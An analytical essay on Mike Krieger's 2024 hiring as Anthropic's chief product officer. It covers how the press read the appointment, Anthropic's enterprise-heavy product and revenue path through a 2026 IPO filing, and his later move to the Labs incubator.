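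By June 2026, when Krieger was running Labs, people were publicly arguing about Anthropic's warnings of danger. In April the company had announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely because it was so good at hacking. Two months later it made Fable, a version with safeguards, generally available. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* cited this sequence as a reason to sympathize with the cynics who saw such announcements as scaremongering for marketing.

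Fortune (2026) reported that researchers were angry at Anthropic and accused it of quietly limiting what Fable would do for people developing AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". This is a more serious charge than calling safety marketing, because it means a company could use safety rules to hold back competitors.

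Then the federal government forced Anthropic to take both Fable and Mythos off the market. Days later, on 18 June, Krieger appeared at a conference in San Francisco hosted by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (Big Technology, 2026). According to episode listings for *Big Technology Podcast*, Kantrowitz and his guests had asked in April whether Mythos was marketing, and in early June whether Anthropic's claim that AI might soon be able to improve itself was marketing too. Krieger insisted that the warnings were "material rather than marketing", in the words of his episode's description.

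The timing helps his case a little. Warnings can make a product sound powerful, but a company that has called its own model dangerous can't easily object when a government agrees, and Anthropic had just lost the ability to sell its best models. In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) called the company's position impossible, after six months that began with a 19,000-word essay of warning and ended with the shutdown. Even so, a warning can be sincere and still bring in customers. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), whose fiancé works at Anthropic, conceded that people could reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing and of trying to steer regulation, but argued for taking their warnings seriously.

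Krieger had an obvious interest in defending his employer, and he was speaking two years after he chose it. His defence shows that he was willing to stand by the company's warnings publicly during a bad week, but it is weaker evidence of why he chose Anthropic in 2024 than his recollection of the interviews with its founders.

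## How the press read the appointment, and what Anthropic built next

Reporters covering Krieger's appointment on 15 and 16 May 2024 hardly mentioned safety. They treated the appointment as product news and disagreed about whether Anthropic had hired him to win over consumers or companies. His own post at the time was about helping people and companies get their work done, so we can check both his account and the reporters' against what Anthropic built next.

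### Six stories and one press release

*Instagram's co-founder is Anthropic's new chief product officer*, in The Verge, gave the most careful reading of the appointment. It noted that Anthropic had released an iPhone app long after many of its competitors. The company seemed to have spent years on its core technology and now needed products, with "no time to waste". The article also suggested, based on the phrase about the workplace at the end of Dario Amodei's quotation, that Krieger's job might be to find business uses for Claude, "at least at first".

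In TechCrunch's *Anthropic hires Instagram co-founder as head of product*, Wiggers (2024) guessed almost the reverse, taking the hire to mean that Anthropic wanted to go "aggressively after the consumer market too". OpenAI had just demonstrated a more conversational ChatGPT, and Google had previewed upgrades to its Gemini chatbot. But the article also quoted Amodei's remark about the workplace and listed business services among Krieger's duties. Axios (2024) also linked the hire to a push for consumers, directly above the same quotation.

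CNBC's reporter, in a story carried by NBC Washington, wrote that Claude competed with ChatGPT in both markets and that the hire was "likely meant to further that competition". A Reuters story, which Gulf News published as *Anthropic taps Instagram co-founder as product chief*, said Anthropic wanted to get ahead of its rivals and had just launched a business plan to "grab corporate dollars".

VentureBeat was gloomier. Its reporter thought Anthropic was "once again on the defensive" in the week of GPT-4o and Google's I/O developer conference, and that it "clearly" dreamed of reaching Instagram's scale. The reporter inferred the second point from the press release's mention of Instagram's billion users, but any employer would mention a new executive's best-known achievement, even without hoping to match it.

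Most of the facts in all six stories came from the release, including Krieger's duties and the figures from Instagram. Five of the six quoted Amodei on the workplace, though only The Verge's reporter remarked on the phrase. The reporters mostly added context, such as the late app, the funding totals and how Claude compared with OpenAI's newest models. VentureBeat also found a post by Alex Albert, who worked on developer relations at Anthropic, comparing the mood there to a training montage in a Rocky film.

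None of the six articles quoted an interview with Krieger. Only Wiggers printed his statement from the release, so the other five left out his words "trustworthy" and "principles". The consumer reading was based on his career and on what OpenAI and Google were doing that week. The business reading had better evidence because it was based on what his new boss said about the job, though that was only a few words.

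### The resignations at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned from the company on Tuesday 14 May. Together they had run its "superalignment" team, which studied how to keep future, more powerful AI under control. The next morning, Fortune (2024) reported that a run of departures had raised questions about whether OpenAI's safety team was "gradually being hollowed out". Anthropic announced Krieger's appointment the same morning.

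A reporter could have pointed out that Anthropic, a laboratory founded on worry about AI, had just hired the co-founder of Instagram, an app that critics blamed for harming teenagers. At the same time, its main rival, OpenAI, was losing people who shared Anthropic's worry about AI.

Axios's newsletter of 16 May led with Sutskever's exit from OpenAI under the headline "Doomers have lost the AI fight". The item argued that all of OpenAI's competitors had accepted the OpenAI chief executive's belief in spreading AI quickly and widely. The second item was Krieger's appointment. Axios did not connect the two items, though a safety-minded lab hiring Instagram's co-founder to help it reach consumers would have been a ready example for the first.

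Newcomer's *OpenAI & Google Square Off… Anthropic Nabs Instagram Co-Founder* covered the same week and described its common thread as "it's all about product". It discussed the resignations as a problem for OpenAI, naming Anthropic only as one of the competitors that made Sutskever's caution a disadvantage. No outlet appears to have said that week that Krieger was an odd choice for a company like Anthropic, or that the resignations helped explain his decision.

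Leike had joined Anthropic too before the end of the month. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, argued that a company's safety record was starting to matter in hiring, and that Anthropic had gained the most from this so far. The article did not mention Krieger, and his case would have been a poor fit because he had been running a news app, whereas Leike had left a rival lab over safety and taken up nearly the same work at Anthropic.

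Leike's move is still some evidence about whether the hire conflicted with Anthropic's aims. He had complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then joined Anthropic about two weeks after it appointed its first product chief. He evidently did not think the appointment meant that Anthropic would also put products ahead of safety.

In an early 2025 interview with The Verge, *Anthropic's plan to win the AI race*, the interviewer asked Krieger what he would tell someone choosing between jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Krieger, who had wanted an employer that took risk seriously from the start, said that Anthropic put more emphasis on safety. But he conceded that this showed "a little bit less" on the product side, which was his department, than in pure research.

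### Products before Krieger

Anthropic was already turning towards products when it hired Krieger. The Verge's headline, *Anthropic finally releases a Claude mobile app*, suggests that the iPhone app released on 1 May seemed overdue. TechRepublic reported that the Team plan released with it cost $30 per user per month, with a minimum of five users. Daniela Amodei told CNBC that the plan had been in development for several quarters, so work on it began before Claude 3 and therefore before Joel Lewenstein's message to Krieger.

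In *Introducing the Claude Team plan and iOS app*, Anthropic also promised to connect Claude within weeks to outside data sources, such as a firm's code or customer records. Krieger praised this kind of scaffolding in his post two weeks later. He may have thought of it independently, but his new employer had already planned it.

The European launch followed on 13 or 14 May, depending on the report. AFP's *Anthropic AI assistant 'Claude' arrives in Europe* (2024), filed from San Francisco, dated the announcement to Monday the 13th. Davies (2024), in *OpenAI rival Anthropic launches chatbot Claude in Europe*, wrote for Euronews that Europeans could use Claude as of Tuesday, hours after OpenAI presented GPT-4o. The time difference probably explains the discrepancy, since Monday afternoon in California is already Tuesday in much of Europe.

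Davies also quoted the company's description of Claude as "as trustworthy as it is capable". A day later, in his statement in the release, Krieger praised Anthropic for building "capable and trustworthy" systems. The repeated adjectives add to the evidence that the company supplied some of his wording.

Anthropic named Krishna Rao finance chief on 21 May and said he would help it build on "strong enterprise momentum" and expand abroad. Reuters mentioned Krieger's hiring in its report on Rao and noted that Anthropic had projected more than $850 million in annualized revenue by the end of 2024. In the three weeks to 21 May, the company released its first phone app and a subscription plan for businesses, launched in Europe, and hired heads of product and finance.

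Anthropic was interested in business customers even earlier. Its *Newsroom* announcements from 2023 include partnerships with the video-call company Zoom, the consultancy BCG and the data company Scale. The Scale partnership was explicitly meant to bring AI to enterprises. Claude had also become available through Amazon's cloud service.

This order of events makes it hard to credit or blame Krieger for turning a research lab into a business. It also bears on his stated reasons, since the launches of early May show that Anthropic did have some of the momentum he told Patel he had wanted. Anyone who joined that month for the company's caution was also joining a company that had begun to sell its products aggressively.

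### Consumers or companies

For a few months after Krieger arrived, both readings of his job looked reasonable. The newsroom list for summer 2024 includes an Android app and launches in Canada and Brazil, which fit the consumer reading. It also includes expanded access for governments, several developer tools and a partnership with Salesforce, which sells software to businesses. In September Anthropic introduced Claude for Enterprise, a plan for larger organisations. Krieger also emphasised work in his interview with Patel that month, when he criticised the "anything box" and gave the example of the planning documents.

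When The Verge asked Krieger in early 2025 whether Anthropic was a consumer company, an enterprise company or both, he replied that it wanted to help people get work done and was less focused on entertainment. He hoped Claude would reach as many people as possible, but "the critical path isn't through mass-market consumer adoption right now". He said Anthropic would concentrate on building the best models and on agents for particular kinds of work, starting with Claude Code, which he said had drawn 100,000 users in its first week.

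Krieger's remark that popularity was not the point agrees with his own post and with what Dario Amodei said about the workplace on the day of the appointment, before anyone could know how Claude would do with the public under Krieger. Krieger had good reason to play down popularity, since Claude was far less popular than ChatGPT, but an excuse invented in 2025 would not have matched both statements so well.

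Krieger still expressed interest in consumer products. He said running a service with a billion users had been "really fun", and he thought companies had built far too little for consumers with AI. If he had mainly wanted to repeat Instagram, he could have tried to fill that gap, but Anthropic would have been a strange place to do it.

In Krieger's third week, Anthropic began working with Amazon on a new version of its voice assistant, Alexa, and he wrote a simple prototype himself. He told The Verge that the work forced Anthropic to fit about a year of speed improvements into three to six months. Claude reached some of its consumers through Amazon's devices, which already had an audience, so Anthropic did not need to build a household product of its own.

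In the same interview, he gave a reason for joining that he had not put this way in 2024. He thought Anthropic could play "a unique role" in shaping how people and AI work together, and asked how it could "empower rather than just be a pure replacement for people". His release statement had similarly mentioned systems that "empower humans". A few months after the interview, he told Lenny Rachitsky that helping AI go well had been his strongest reason for joining. That answer was a less sudden change than a comparison with the Decoder interview alone would suggest.

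It is less clear whether the products match this hope. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in its October 2026 filing, the company anticipates millions of autonomous collaborators working on weeks-long assignments. Such a system might empower the managers who assign the work and replace the people who used to do it.

The filing is more useful on the question of customers. Franzen reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Sacra gave a breakdown for the 12 months to September 2026:

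| Customers | Number | Revenue | Share of revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying $100,000 or more a year | more than 11,900 | $26.1 billion | 74% | about $2.2 million |
| All others | about 40 million | about $9.2 billion | 26% | about $230 |

The second row's revenue and both averages follow from the other figures. An average of $230 a year suggests that most of the smaller customers are individual subscribers, but the group must also include small firms and developers, so consumers account for less than 26 percent of revenue. This fits PitchBook's (2026) earlier estimate of an 80 percent enterprise share.

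MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Gemini. An Emarketer analyst called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

An Instagram-sized audience would also be worth less to Anthropic than it was to Instagram. Instagram sells advertising, so it can earn money from people who pay nothing. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the filing contains no plan to sell ads. Without ads, a free Claude user uses Anthropic's computing power and brings in revenue only by subscribing later or persuading an employer to buy it.

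Revenue shows where a company succeeded, which may not be where it aimed. But Boris Cherny also described Anthropic's aim, telling Fortune (2026) that the company built consumer products but that "really, the focus is enterprise". The Verge's guess of May 2024 therefore held up best, and VentureBeat's hope of Instagram's scale held up worst.

The consumer reading had some basis, though. The $9.2 billion from smaller customers is more than ten times the annualized revenue Anthropic had projected for its whole business at the end of 2024. TBPN Digest (2026) reported in February 2026 that the company had hired Adam Feldman to lead consumer product and had advertised during the Super Bowl. Wiggers was partly right that Anthropic wanted the consumer market "too". But Anthropic hired Feldman almost two years after Krieger, who by then no longer ran the product organisation.

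### From chief product officer to Labs

Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Krieger would step down as chief product officer to help lead Labs. Field reported in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* that his new title would be "member of technical staff" and that he would report to Daniela Amodei. He would run the group with Ben Mann, who had been leading product engineering, and they hoped to double its size within six months. Ami Vora, the head of product, took over Krieger's duties.

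Krieger told Field that AI models were advancing so fast that "the window to shape how they're used is now", and that he was "getting back into builder mode". He wanted to work on products that would help solve the world's hardest problems. Daniela Amodei said the pace of AI called for a different way of building and organising, and that Labs gave the company room to explore.

Neither of them mentioned that he had told her a few months earlier that he wanted to leave and found a company. He disclosed this only in the spring, to Sources. He was honest about builder mode, since he did want to build again. But a reader in January would have concluded that he was moving because of the speed of AI, when his dissatisfaction with the old job explained the timing better. This is the only career move at Anthropic for which both his official statement and a franker later account exist, and he left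 the less flattering half out of the official one. His May 2024 statement may well have been incomplete in the same way, omitting the failed app and the identity crisis.

In Labs he led a project on agents that can work for long periods, which contributed to a product called Managed Agents. Four months after he had stopped being responsible for the company's products, he told Sources that Anthropic should do more in health, the consumer market he kept coming back to. He thought the newest models had finally made AI analysis of genetic and laboratory data "actually useful versus cute".
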